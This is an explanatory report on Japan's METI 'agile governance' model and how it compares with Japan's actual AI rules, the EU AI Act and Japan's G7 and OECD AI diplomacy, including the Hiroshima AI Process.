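# Japan's agile governance and its preference for non-binding international AI rules

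## What is agile governance, and why did Japan's economy ministry propose it?

Agile governance is a model of regulation in which government, companies and citizens keep revising the rules for a technology and the goals those rules serve. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promotes Japanese industry and regulates parts of it, developed the model in a series of reports that began in 2020. METI argued that detailed laws fixed in advance cannot keep up with digital technology. The idea has drawn attention because Japan has since taken a light approach to artificial intelligence (AI). Its 2025 framework law on AI carries no penalties for companies, and abroad it has preferred voluntary principles to binding rules. It is hard to say how much of this approach comes from agile governance, partly because Japanese officials were promoting non-binding AI principles abroad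 before METI's first report came out.

Hard law means statutes and regulations that courts or regulators can enforce. Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that aim to steer conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025) classes the constitution, statutes and government orders as hard law, and standards, guidelines and informal agreements as soft law. People often treat agile governance and soft law as the same thing. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Japan's AI policy as an agile, "soft-law approach". That may be a fair description of the policy, but METI's model also includes a good deal of hard law, some of it quite severe.

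METI designed the model for what the Japanese government has since 2016 called Society 5.0, a human-centred society that joins digital and physical systems. The numbering starts with hunter-gatherer society as 1.0 and reaches the information society at 4.0. In Society 5.0, street sensors might collect weather and traffic data that guide rescue services, buses and self-driving cars in a disaster. For regulators, the change is that machines may make decisions that people made in the information society. A computer that once stored an X-ray for a doctor to read may now read the image itself, and perhaps act on it too.

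### The reports and their authors

METI set up a Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 in 2019. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, with the law professor George Shishido as vice chair. The first report lists thirteen members: academics, commercial lawyers, a partner at the accounting firm PwC and executives from companies such as NEC. None of them came from a consumer or citizens' group, although agile governance gives citizens a standing role. Hiroki Habuka, a METI official, led the first project and was lead author of the next two reports.

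The first report, *Governance Innovation* (METI, July 2020), argued that the state should share the work of making, monitoring and enforcing rules with companies and communities. Version 2, which METI published in July 2021, named the model, described its cycle and made detailed proposals on sanctions and liability. The third report, *Agile Governance Update* (METI, August 2022), provided an overview and the practical steps, both of which readers had requested, according to METI's announcement. A fourth followed in September 2025, in Japanese, on reforming regulation, sanctions and liability together. The term is still in political use, and the ruling party's 2026 AI white paper promotes "responsible" agile governance, according to the MLex article *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*.

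The phrase "agile governance" predates METI's use of it. "Agile" comes from software development, where programmers build in short rounds because they expect the requirements to change. The World Economic Forum applied the idea to policymaking in 2018. Others use the phrase more loosely. The OECD's *Agile mechanisms for responsible technology development* (2025), for example, applies it to efforts to make traditional governance more adaptive and flexible.

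### What METI thought was wrong with existing law

METI's motive was partly economic. In Version 2, it noted that Japan ranked 27th of 63 economies in a 2020 index of digital competitiveness, and partly blamed a rigid regulatory framework. In the preface to the first report, Yanagawa offers a more cultural explanation, which is that Japan is slow to revise laws, possibly because its lawmakers are so anxious to avoid mistakes.

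The diagnosis has four parts. The first is that rules go out of date. Traditional law divides the economy into industries and sets duties for each, but digital businesses cross those boundaries and change quickly. METI's 2022 Update gives the example of plants that handle high-pressure gas, which in principle must shut down once a year for a safety inspection. That made sense when inspection meant people looking at equipment. Since 2017, plants with live sensor data and advanced risk management have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping.

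Outsiders also struggle to monitor complex systems. An annual check reveals little about software that changes every week, and the company holds most of the data. Yanagawa concedes that this is an old problem, since bank regulators have long assumed that banks know more than their supervisors. He thinks the difference now is that source code determines much of what companies do, so the state has to control programs with laws written in ordinary language.

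It is also hard to decide who is to blame when an automated system causes harm. Suppose several sellers in the same market use pricing algorithms that each independently maximize profit. Together, the algorithms could result in the high prices a cartel would charge, though no designer planned it. METI returns to the problem in the 2025 report with a Japanese court case. In 2020 a court in Yokohama convicted a driver over a fatal accident that happened while a driver-assistance system was running. The driver had become very sleepy and should have stopped. But research suggests that people pay less attention when a machine does most of the work, and that even trained people miss very rare events. If so, punishing drivers will not make the system much safer. Shifting all the blame to the manufacturer is also a problem, because nobody yet knows which design would be safe.

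Finally, digital services cross the borders at which national law stops. The 2022 Update adds that regulating them is also difficult within a government, because a single travel app may combine trains, taxis, payments and personal data, each of which belongs to a different ministry.

This diagnosis is plausible, but in Version 2 METI supports it with reasoning and examples and does not measure how often outdated law has blocked or failed to control anything. METI cites a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 changes to laws and regulations worldwide in 2019, or 217 per business day, to show why companies need compliance software. But the count also suggests that constant revision is expensive for the people who have to follow the rules, and an agile system would revise them more often.

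The Study Group's stated aims were to encourage innovation, control its risks, and use new technology in governing. "We are not aiming merely for the easing of regulations," Shishido wrote in METI's first report. METI's favourite cautionary example is a high-tech district in Toronto that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced in 2017. No law stopped the project, but the company cancelled it in 2020 after residents objected to how it would handle their data. METI believes the company failed because it never offered governance that people could trust.

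### The cycle and its two loops

In Version 2, METI illustrates the cycle with an online platform that connects sellers and buyers. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. The platform analyses its conditions and risks, including the market, the technology and the law.
2. It sets goals, such as fair competition between sellers, privacy for buyers and quick settlement of disputes. These may conflict.
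3. It designs a system to meet them. "System" here covers technology, rules and people, so software that flags illegal listings counts, and so does a complaints desk.
4. It runs the system, monitors it with live data where it can, and explains to the people affected what the goals, risks and remedies are.
5. It evaluates the results with those people.
6. It makes improvements.

The last step can lead back to step 3 or step 1. If the platform has missed its goals, it returns to step 3 and redesigns the system, for example by changing its filter when too many illegal listings get through. METI compares this inner loop to "plan, do, check, act", a standard routine in business management. The outer loop returns to step 1 to reconsider the goals themselves, which may be necessary even if the platform has hit every target. For example, sellers may have started to produce fake reviews with AI, so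 "fair competition" now has to cover those too. The outer loop and the duty to explain are what METI adds to ordinary management practice.

Governments can apply the same cycle to their own laws, and one Japanese statute works roughly this way. Since 2021 an act on digital platforms has required designated companies to disclose their trading terms, set up their own procedures and file a self-assessment each year. The economy minister reviews the assessment, listens to sellers, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The platform should then improve voluntarily. The first review took place in December 2022. By early 2026 the government had reached its fourth, covering online shops, app stores and two kinds of digital advertising, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments February 2026* (2026). This shows that the government can repeat the cycle,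 but not that the platforms treat anyone better.

METI sorts the goals that agile governance keeps revising into layers, which change at different speeds. Happiness and liberty are at the top, values such as human rights and democracy are below them, and more concrete goals, such as privacy and fair competition, are at the bottom. In the 2022 Update, METI says that constitutional values change slowly, through wide deliberation, and that the fast cycle applies to the lowest layer, for instance in running a drone delivery service. But METI also expects values that small groups work out at the bottom to alter the higher ones more often than they do today, so the layers may only partly reassure people who want rights to stay fixed.

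### Governance of governance

Companies, regulators, markets and communities can each run their own cycle, so somebody has to decide which of them should handle what. METI calls this decision "governance of governance". In METI's example in Version 2, statute sets the required level of safety or fairness, and companies choose how to reach it. Customers and communities keep judging the companies, while government or a neutral body brings the parties together to build any shared infrastructure they need.

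The mix depends on how dangerous the technology is. For nuclear power plants, where an accident could be catastrophic, METI accepts that law may have to set even the detailed rules. It would often leave low-risk technologies to the market, without regulation. Where buyers cannot judge whether a product meets its goals, specialist certifiers could do so for them. METI's agile governance therefore allows the kind of prescriptive law it criticises, and the debate is then about which technologies are dangerous enough to need it.

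Version 2 calls for specialised public agencies to settle that argument, with experts and other interested parties taking part. In the 2022 Update, METI wants the discussion to be neutral but expects business to lead it, because business has the most information about new technology. That makes neutrality difficult, since a carmaker that leads the discussion about which of its risks belong in statute has a stake in the answer.

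### Goals in statute, and penalties behind them

The model's legal core is goal-based regulation, in which the law sets the required result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. A rule-based law would require a plant to shut down every year for inspection, whereas a goal-based law would set the level of safety the plant must maintain. In Version 2, METI treats these statutory goals as a minimum for everyone, to which companies add their own goals.

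Soft law then has a supporting role. Guidelines and standards show companies how they might meet the statutory goal, which especially helps small firms because they may lack the budget to work it out alone. METI is somewhat skeptical about how much this can achieve. Guidelines are easier to revise than statutes but still lag behind technology, and if authorities treat them as binding, they can obstruct innovation as regulations do.

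Companies would also have to "comply and explain", which means meeting the goal and telling the people affected how they do so and what risks remain, though they could withhold trade secrets. The phrase adapts the "comply or explain" rule in Japan's Corporate Governance Code, under which listed companies follow a principle or say why they do not. In a survey that METI cites in the Update, half the companies leaned towards complying as far as possible to avoid explaining, and 28% admitted that some of their compliance was only formal.

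Version 2 backs this with penalties that "companies will see as threats". METI suggests fines based on turnover, so that a large company cannot treat them as a small cost of doing business, and certificates that a company needs to operate and would lose if convicted. A company that finds its own wrongdoing, reports it, cooperates with investigators and prevents a repeat would escape most or all of the penalty. This leniency depends on heavy penalties, since a company has little reason to confess if the penalty for staying silent is mild. Whistleblowers could receive money, which METI considers especially useful for fraud involving AI. Prosecutors could also offer deferred prosecution agreements, which put a case on hold while the company cooperates and reforms.

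None of this is soft law, though the reports are partly why readers might think it is. Version 2 includes a column by Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University and a member of the Study Group, who predicts that soft law will overtake hard law as the main means of enforcing rights. The softer parts of the programme also came first. METI could already cite guidelines on AI governance and on privacy by January 2022, but in September 2025 it was still presenting strict liability and deferred prosecution as reforms for Japan to consider.

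### Who pays when a self-driving car crashes

The liability proposal is the most carefully argued part of Version 2. Self-driving cars may reduce the total number of accidents, but statistical software will sometimes fail even when everyone has done a good job. Fault-based law handles this badly because the victim has to show that a company was careless, and the company has the data. Japan's product liability law does not require proof of fault, but it covers only physical goods with a "defect". That leaves out algorithms and fits poorly with a well-made system that crashes very rarely.

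METI therefore proposes strict liability for risks that a company can calculate. The provider would pay for the harm even if it was not at fault and the product was not defective. Suppose a maker has 100,000 cars on the road, and 10 accidents a year are unavoidable even with the best current technology. If each accident causes 50 million yen of damage, the maker owes 500 million yen a year, or 5,000 yen per car, which it can add to the price. Victims receive compensation without a long dispute about whether the maker was careless.

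The maker also has a reason to improve its cars. If a new sensor would prevent five of the ten accidents, it would save 2,500 yen per car each year, and the maker will fit it if it costs less than that. No official has to write a rule about sensors, which appeals to METI because it doubts officials can write such rules in time. But the maker has the right incentive only if compensation reflects the whole harm and the maker can afford to pay it. METI looks to insurance to ensure that makers can pay, but notes that insured companies may become careless.

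Cars from two makers might also cause an accident by reacting to each other, and to a new traffic-signal system, in a way that nobody had foreseen. The makers would have no accident rate from which to calculate an amount to add to the price. METI uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Strict liability for uncertainty might frighten companies away from new technology altogether. So a company could be spared sanctions if it had taken proper preventive measures, reported the accident promptly, helped the investigation and improved its product.

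The Update presents this as a flowchart. After a foreseeable accident, the company provides information and compensates the victims, and the case closes. After an unforeseeable one, METI would defer prosecution and excuse the company from paying compensation if it cooperates and makes the improvements, while a public fund pays the victims. A company that refuses faces heavy fines and loses its certification. The investigation is meant to turn uncertainty into risk. Once experts understand how the two makers' cars came to collide, the next such accident is foreseeable, and the price includes its cost along with those of other foreseeable accidents.

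### The costs METI admits

METI acknowledges in Version 2 that if goals and rules keep changing, it becomes harder to rely on hard law and scrutiny by judges. A court needs a settled standard to judge what a company or an official did. METI proposes that regulators publish more than they do now, specifically the policy behind each goal and the codes of conduct and procedures that follow from it. That would help, but the same regulators would still both write the standard and apply it. *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, Oberlaender's 2026 conference paper on the four reports, also finds that the trade-off between legal certainty and adaptability remains unresolved.

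The exemption for unforeseeable accidents also poses problems. METI concedes that the line between calculable risk and true uncertainty will be hard to draw. It also concedes that the early stages may bring moral hazard, where companies take less care because they expect to be excused, and regulatory capture, where regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. It expects both problems to fade as cases accumulate and people learn which accidents were foreseeable.

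This seems optimistic. The case for agile governance rests on the claim that companies know far more about their systems than the state does, yet the exemption requires the state to judge what a company could have known. Every company will have an incentive to call its accident unforeseeable. In its 2025 report, METI tightens the test so that a company escapes liability only if it searched properly for risks and still missed the one that caused the accident. That condition is sensible, but somebody must still decide whether the search was good enough, which seems very similar to deciding whether the company was at fault, as under the old approach.

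## How do Japan's AI rules differ from the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is a binding law that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure that some others are AI, and leaves the rest to voluntary measures. Japan has no equivalent. Its general rules for AI companies are guidelines, and its AI law carries no penalties, though in November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add some.

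The two approaches already differed in 2021. The European Commission proposed its Act on 21 April, and eleven weeks later METI published *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), written by its Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented. The group considered non-binding guidelines, international standards, a binding general AI law, and rules for specific targets such as self-driving cars or facial recognition.

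Japan chose guidelines, supported by standards, and considered a binding general law "unnecessary at the moment". In fields such as cars and medicine, it said the existing regulators should adapt their own rules.

The group's main argument was that companies did not know how to apply Japan's existing AI principles, such as fairness and privacy. Members of one industry group had tried to turn the principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed something between the two. The group also thought that a law aimed at a technology would cover too many uses, since facial recognition that unlocks a phone is different from facial recognition in cameras all over a city. Technical progress might also remove some of the risks that a law was written to address.

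The practical argument is a good reason to write guidelines, but it does not show that guidelines are enough, since a country can have both guidelines and a binding law. The group's two grounds for rejecting a binding law were industry opinion and a government handbook meant to make consumers better informed about AI. Much of the industry opinion came from comments that companies had sent to the European Commission. The European consumer organisation BEUC had complained to the Commission that its plans covered too little. The group mentioned this complaint but did not answer it, even though two of its members came from consumer organisations.

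The group acknowledged that companies might have little reason to follow a guideline, so it suggested giving those that respect the principles extra points when they bid for government contracts. It left enforcement and liability for later discussion.

### From the 2021 report to the AI Guidelines for Business

METI issued its first AI governance guidelines in January 2022. Ichikawa dates Japan's choice of soft law for AI to these guidelines. After the release of ChatGPT, the government set up an AI Strategy Council, which in June 2023 told METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) to merge their separate guidelines and take account of generative AI. The ministries issued the resulting AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025.

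Japan plans to update its AI Guidelines for Business again in March 2027. The update would cover AI agents, which act on their own, and robots, according to *AI Guidelines for Business to be updated next March* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞). Its measures would include limiting what an agent is permitted to do and stopping it when something goes wrong.

So the guidelines do change often, as METI wanted, but it is less clear that outsiders have much say in the changes. A working group has been reviewing the section on risks since August 2026, and the officials running it withheld their briefing papers for its first three meetings, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI risk working group moves towards a draft classification* (2026). Agile governance expects the people affected by a rule to help evaluate it, which is difficult if they cannot see the drafts.

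### The argument over binding law in 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 a project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI systems to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa thinks the team wanted to avoid criticism that Japan had inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, and to keep Japanese law compatible with what the EU and the United States were then planning. Ichikawa doubts that the team was mainly worried about harm in Japan.

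The government did not take up those duties. In an interim report in February 2025, its expert panel recommended keeping regulation sector by sector and otherwise relying on companies' voluntary efforts. The bill the cabinet sent to parliament that month contained no new restrictions on companies. By then the Trump administration had taken office and several governments were shifting their focus from AI safety towards promoting AI, so Japan had less reason to model a law on stricter foreign rules.

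### How the AI Promotion Act works

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act creates a headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to draw up a Basic Plan for AI. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with national and local policy, but there is no penalty if they do not.

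Article 16 contains the government's main power over companies. The state collects information on how people develop and use AI, analyses cases in which improper use has infringed someone's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice, but it cannot order them to do anything.

When a government working group began reviewing Japan's AI Act in October 2026, members said that voluntary information-gathering had succeeded in some cases and failed in others, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act review considers safety duties and orders backed by penalties* (2026). Article 16 is also written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so members questioned whether the government could demand reports when harm was only likely. In November the working group disclosed that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with an investigation under the Article.

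The Basic Plan looks like the part of the system closest to agile governance. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and began revising it about six months later because AI had advanced so quickly. The draft revision put more weight on cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced that the AI Strategy Headquarters had settled the draft second plan and also promised to review the AI Promotion Act, according to the Prime Minister's Office page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters* (2026).

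A third plan should follow around June 2027, but the government is still working out how to tell whether the plans succeed. A separate working group aims to choose the indicators by the end of March 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI panel presents draft vision for 2030* (2026). In METI's cycle, evaluation is supposed to come before improvement, but the government rewrote the plan first, mainly in response to events.

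In August 2026 the government published principles, again non-binding, on disclosing the data that developers use to train AI. In November a new panel began examining who is responsible for contracts that AI agents make, such as an order that exceeds the user's budget. The panel is also considering how much AI may do of the work reserved for licensed professionals, and it planned to set out its basic approach by the end of the year, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Who is responsible if an AI orders over budget?* (2026).

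### The penalties proposed in November 2026

The review of the Act moved quickly. George Shishido, vice chair of METI's original Study Group, chairs the working group, and Naoto Ikegai, who sat on the 2021 expert group, is also a member. The working group's seven members are academics, lawyers, the chief executive of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Like METI's Study Group, it has no member from a consumer group.

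The working group classified AI by whether the system is highly capable and whether it poses one of a few especially serious risks, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It wants binding law only for highly capable systems that pose one of those risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

Providers of such systems would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. A company would face a penalty for ignoring a reporting duty or an order, which the working group calls an "indirect" penalty, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline for AI Act review limits penalties to ignored reports and orders* (2026). Poor safety measures alone would not lead to a penalty. The rules would cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan use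 their systems. A company that merely builds another provider's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties.

The six AI companies that the working group heard from disagreed about regulation. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. Google opposed duties that apply before a system's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that only domestic companies would bear the burden if the rules did not apply to foreign ones.

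On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill, which would include the power to punish companies that disobey orders (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). The government has not yet finalized the bill or submitted it to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, or about $628,000, with up to a year in prison for individuals.

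If the bill passes, Japan will have rules for the largest AI models that resemble the EU's, but with different ways of deciding which models they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Japan has not chosen a threshold. Some working group members expect the computing power needed for a given ability to fall, so that a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models. They want tests of what a model can do in addition to a computing threshold.

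### One hiring tool under both systems

Most AI products are nowhere near that threshold, and the EU and Japanese rules for them still differ widely. Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The vendor trained it on a client's past hires, who were mostly men, and it now ranks women lower.

The EU AI Act has treated recruitment software as high-risk since it was proposed in 2021. The vendor must run a risk management process, check that its training data are relevant and representative, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It must also monitor the tool after selling it and report serious incidents. The data check ought to reveal that most of the past hires were men. If the vendor skips these steps, a regulator can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, even if no applicant has suffered.

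In Japan, the AI Guidelines for Business advise the vendor on many of the same matters, but the vendor can ignore them without penalty. The law applies if something goes wrong. An employer that turns women down because of their sex breaks equal opportunity law, whether or not it used software. Privacy law may also apply. The expert group noted that Japan amended this law in response to concerns about profiling, banning improper use of personal data and making it easier for people to have their data deleted. The government could also investigate and give advice under Article 16. The November bill would not change any of this, because it does not cover CV-screening tools.

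Hiroki Habuka, who led METI's first agile governance project, says the EU enforces a process while Japan enforces an outcome. The EU can punish a vendor for failing to do the required checks, whereas Japan waits to see whether the tool treats people unlawfully before acting.

Japan's approach spares a small vendor with a harmless product a lot of paperwork, and complete paperwork does not prove that a tool is fair. But somebody has to notice the outcome. A rejected applicant usually sees an email, not the ranking, and would need data from thousands of other applications to show that the software disadvantages women. If METI is right that outsiders struggle to monitor digital systems, enforcing outcomes will often fail without a process requirement that companies keep records and show them to someone.

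### Where the contrast is too simple

For now, the vendor's position in Japan and the EU is more similar than the texts of their laws suggest. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify digital law, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on new dates. The duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the EU also has to rely on discrimination and data protection law if a CV-screening tool treats applicants unfairly.

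Japan has many binding laws that apply to AI, but none that covers AI across all sectors. It revised two road laws and set safety standards to let cars drive themselves under certain conditions. Under the Medical Practitioners' Act, a doctor remains responsible for the final diagnosis even if AI helped make it.

The EU also relies on soft law. The Act sets fairly general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of robustness, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. These standards are voluntary, but if a company follows them, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. The EU delayed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

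The EU AI Act's approach is quite close to METI's goal-based regulation. In 2021, the expert group had already observed that the EU's draft requirements on data and robustness matched good practice in existing Japanese quality guidelines, except that the EU would make them obligatory. In this respect, the EU AI Act is arguably closer to METI's model than is the AI Promotion Act, which sets no level of safety or fairness that companies must reach.

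### METI's proposals beside Japanese law

Japan has adopted the non-binding parts of METI's agile governance programme but very little of the binding parts. The table compares METI's main proposals with Japan's position in early December 2026.

| METI's proposal | Does Japan have it for AI? |
|---|---|
| Guidelines that show companies how to meet shared goals | Yes, since 2022 |
| Frequent revision of plans and guidelines | Yes, though the indicators for judging the Basic Plan are unfinished |
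| Goals in statute that companies must meet | Only in sector laws; the November 2026 bill would add a safety duty for the most capable systems |
| A duty to explain to the people affected how the company meets its goals | No general duty; designated digital platforms must disclose their terms and assess themselves |
| Fines based on turnover | No |
| Strict liability for risks that a company can calculate | No |
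| Deferred prosecution for companies that cooperate after an accident | No |

The gap appeared within METI as early as July 2021, when it published both Version 2, which proposed heavy penalties and strict liability, and *AI Governance in Japan*, which recommended mainly soft law. The most likely explanation for what followed is that METI can issue guidelines itself, whereas changing civil liability or criminal procedure requires parliament and the agreement of other ministries. The panel that began in November 2026 may bring liability reform closer, but its questions about AI agents' contracts differ greatly from METI's scheme for compensating accident victims.

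Japan has given companies the freedom to choose their methods without adding serious consequences for failure. This omission matters because METI designed the two to work together.

The November bill would restore only a little of the balance. It fits METI's view that dangerous technologies need stricter rules than harmless ones, and it would let the government issue orders that companies cannot safely ignore. But METI wanted fines based on turnover, as in the EU. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% limit is $300 million, nearly 500 times the maximum that Faisal reports for Japan.

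## How far did agile governance shape Japan's G7 and OECD diplomacy?

Agile governance had only a small influence on Japan's AI diplomacy. It clearly influenced one G7 declaration in 2023, in a passage about new technology in general. But a different ministry, MIC, was already proposing voluntary AI principles abroad four years before METI's first report on agile governance.

### Japan proposed voluntary principles in 2016

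In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then MIC's minister and now prime minister, proposed eight non-binding principles for AI developers: transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy protection, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Yoshinaga (2025) argues in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that the principles provided a foundation for later talks in the G7 and OECD, and that the OECD AI Principles of May 2019 reflect them.

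The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, asks in its principles that AI respect human rights and be transparent, robust, safe and accountable. Governments that adopt them make a political commitment, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. A month after the OECD adopted its principles, the G20, which includes China, India and other large economies, adopted AI principles drawn from them.

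Japan probably helped to start the G7 and OECD discussions of AI principles, but it is hard to say how much of the OECD text came from Japan. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2021* (2021) credits the Takamatsu meeting with setting off those discussions. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), issued at a later meeting in Takasaki, gives a similar account. But MIC organised the Conference and Japan chaired the Takasaki meeting, so neither account is independent. The overlap between Takaichi's eight principles and the OECD's is also weak evidence of influence, because almost any list of AI principles would include privacy and safety. User assistance, perhaps the most distinctive of the eight, is not one of the OECD's principles.

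In 2017 MIC published draft guidelines for AI developers, written for international discussion, and in 2019 it published guidelines for people and companies that use AI. METI set up its own expert group on AI governance only in June 2020. By then Japan already had a voluntary AI policy and could cite an international text.

Japan held the G20 presidency in June 2019, when trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba and endorsed the AI principles. In a separate part of their statement, they used the phrase "Governance Innovation" in calling for flexible policy on the digital economy. METI gave its first report the same title thirteen months later, so the report cannot have been the source of the phrase. But the phrase could still have come from METI, whose minister was one of the meeting's chairs and which set up its Study Group the same year.

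### How METI took the idea abroad

METI also had a plan for agile governance between countries, which, like its domestic programme, went well beyond voluntary principles. In Version 2, METI proposed that governments set shared goals, write rules together, build them into national law and monitor compliance. People around the world would then help evaluate the results. METI wanted the rules to be interoperable, meaning that countries can keep different rules while a company's work under one set counts, or is at least understood, under another. It also wanted governments to agree on when one country's law applies abroad, and to help each other investigate and enforce.

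METI's main example of such cooperation was Agile Nations, which brought Japan together with the United Kingdom, Italy, Denmark, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2020 the seven governments announced a charter to cooperate on rules for innovation, share information and run joint trials. The charter gave METI partners who shared its view of regulation. But it covered innovation in general, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, did not join.

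The OECD came closer to METI's language in October 2021, when it adopted a recommendation on "agile regulatory governance". The recommendation, which is not binding and does not focus on AI, asks governments to keep reviewing their rules, cooperate across borders and adapt how they enforce the law as technology changes. Japan agreed to the text as a member, but it is unclear how much of it Japan proposed. Although the recommendation appeared three months after METI's Version 2, OECD members adopt recommendations jointly, and the World Economic Forum had been promoting agile regulation since 2018.

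### What the G7 agreed at Takasaki

The best evidence for METI's influence comes from three days in April 2023. On 28 April, METI and the World Economic Forum held a conference in Shibukawa as an official side event to the G7 digital ministers' meeting in nearby Takasaki. There, a task force of experts and business representatives from G7 countries presented governance principles for "cyber-physical systems", METI's term for the networks of software, sensors and machines that Society 5.0 would run on.

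The task force's principles closely resemble Version 2. The task force asks companies to evaluate their own systems, consult the people affected and keep updating the systems in response. Certifiers would help the public decide which systems to trust. Governments would explore effective sanctions and suitable liability rules, and the task force mentions strict liability and deferred prosecution as options. It also proposes legal remedies for people whom designers exclude from decisions that significantly affect them. The task force also cited the OECD's 2021 recommendation, so METI was not the only influence.

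The ministers met over the next two days, and METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, raised "Governance Innovation" for debate. In the declaration, the ministers acknowledged the need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks" and for a "possible common approach" based on the task force's work. The idea can therefore be traced from METI's 2021 report to the task force, and then to a text that all the G7 governments accepted.

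METI reported in *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023) that participants agreed with the "five principles of agile governance", which are the rule of law, appropriate procedures, democracy, respect for human rights and making use of the opportunities of innovation. The ministers' declaration includes all five but does not call them principles of agile governance. G7 countries had committed to the first four long before METI wrote about them, and no industry minister would oppose the fifth. None of the five commits a government to revise its goals regularly or to let companies choose how to meet those goals.

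The ministers also left the task force's proposals for strict liability, deferred prosecution and sanctions out of the passage. As in Japan, the general idea of flexibility was much easier to adopt than the penalties METI wanted to back it up.

The passage appears in the declaration's section on emerging technologies. The separate section on AI does not use the word "agile". In that section, the ministers recalled the 2016 talks, reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles and said that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They wanted AI rules to be "risk-based and forward-looking", a phrase the EU could accept while it was still negotiating the AI Act.

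Annex 5 of the declaration, an action plan on interoperability, set out the practical work on AI. The G7 (2023) promised to promote international technical standards and to hold a workshop on tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. The G7 also planned to work with the OECD and others on ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy. METI had called for interoperable rules two years earlier, but any group of countries with different laws has reason to want them. For example, a company that sells the same product in Germany and Japan would rather write one risk assessment that both countries understand than write two separate ones.

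### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

Three weeks after the Takasaki meeting, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 leaders' summit. ChatGPT had been released about six months earlier, and the digital ministers had already said they would hold further talks on generative AI. Officials negotiated through the summer and autumn, and the G7 completed the framework in December 2023.

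The main texts of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process are voluntary. The G7 first agreed on eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and on a code of conduct that turns them into eleven more detailed actions. Under the code, developers should test a system and reduce its risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish what the system can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, protect their models from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content where this is technically feasible. Other actions cover research priorities, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. In December 2023 the G7 extended the principles, where relevant, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on responsible use.

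A code like this is of little use if nobody knows who follows it, so in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which developers describe what they do. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire based on the themes of the code. When asked about risk, for example, a chatbot maker might write that outside testers attack each new model before release, and that managers delay the release if the testers find a serious fault. The company also describes its security, its handling of incidents and its labelling of AI content. The OECD publishes the answers on its website, where customers, journalists and competitors can compare them with those of other companies.

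No auditor checks whether the testers did the work, how managers decided which faults were serious, or whether the company released a model that had failed. There is no pass mark, so a company with weak safeguards can take part by publishing an accurate report. The G7 has no penalty for a company that lies, although a false public statement might break consumer or securities law in some countries. Readers can usefully compare what companies say about themselves, but they cannot tell from the reports alone which company is safest.

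Participation in the scheme has grown, but not among Japanese developers, despite their government's promotion of it. Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, published the first reports in April 2025. When the OECD published answers to a revised questionnaire on 2 October 2026, there were 31 organisations, according to Akinai (2026), in the Nihon Jiji Shimbun article *G7 digital ministers issue chair's statement on frontier AI safety*. Seven were again Japanese, so the number from other countries had doubled from 12 to 24.

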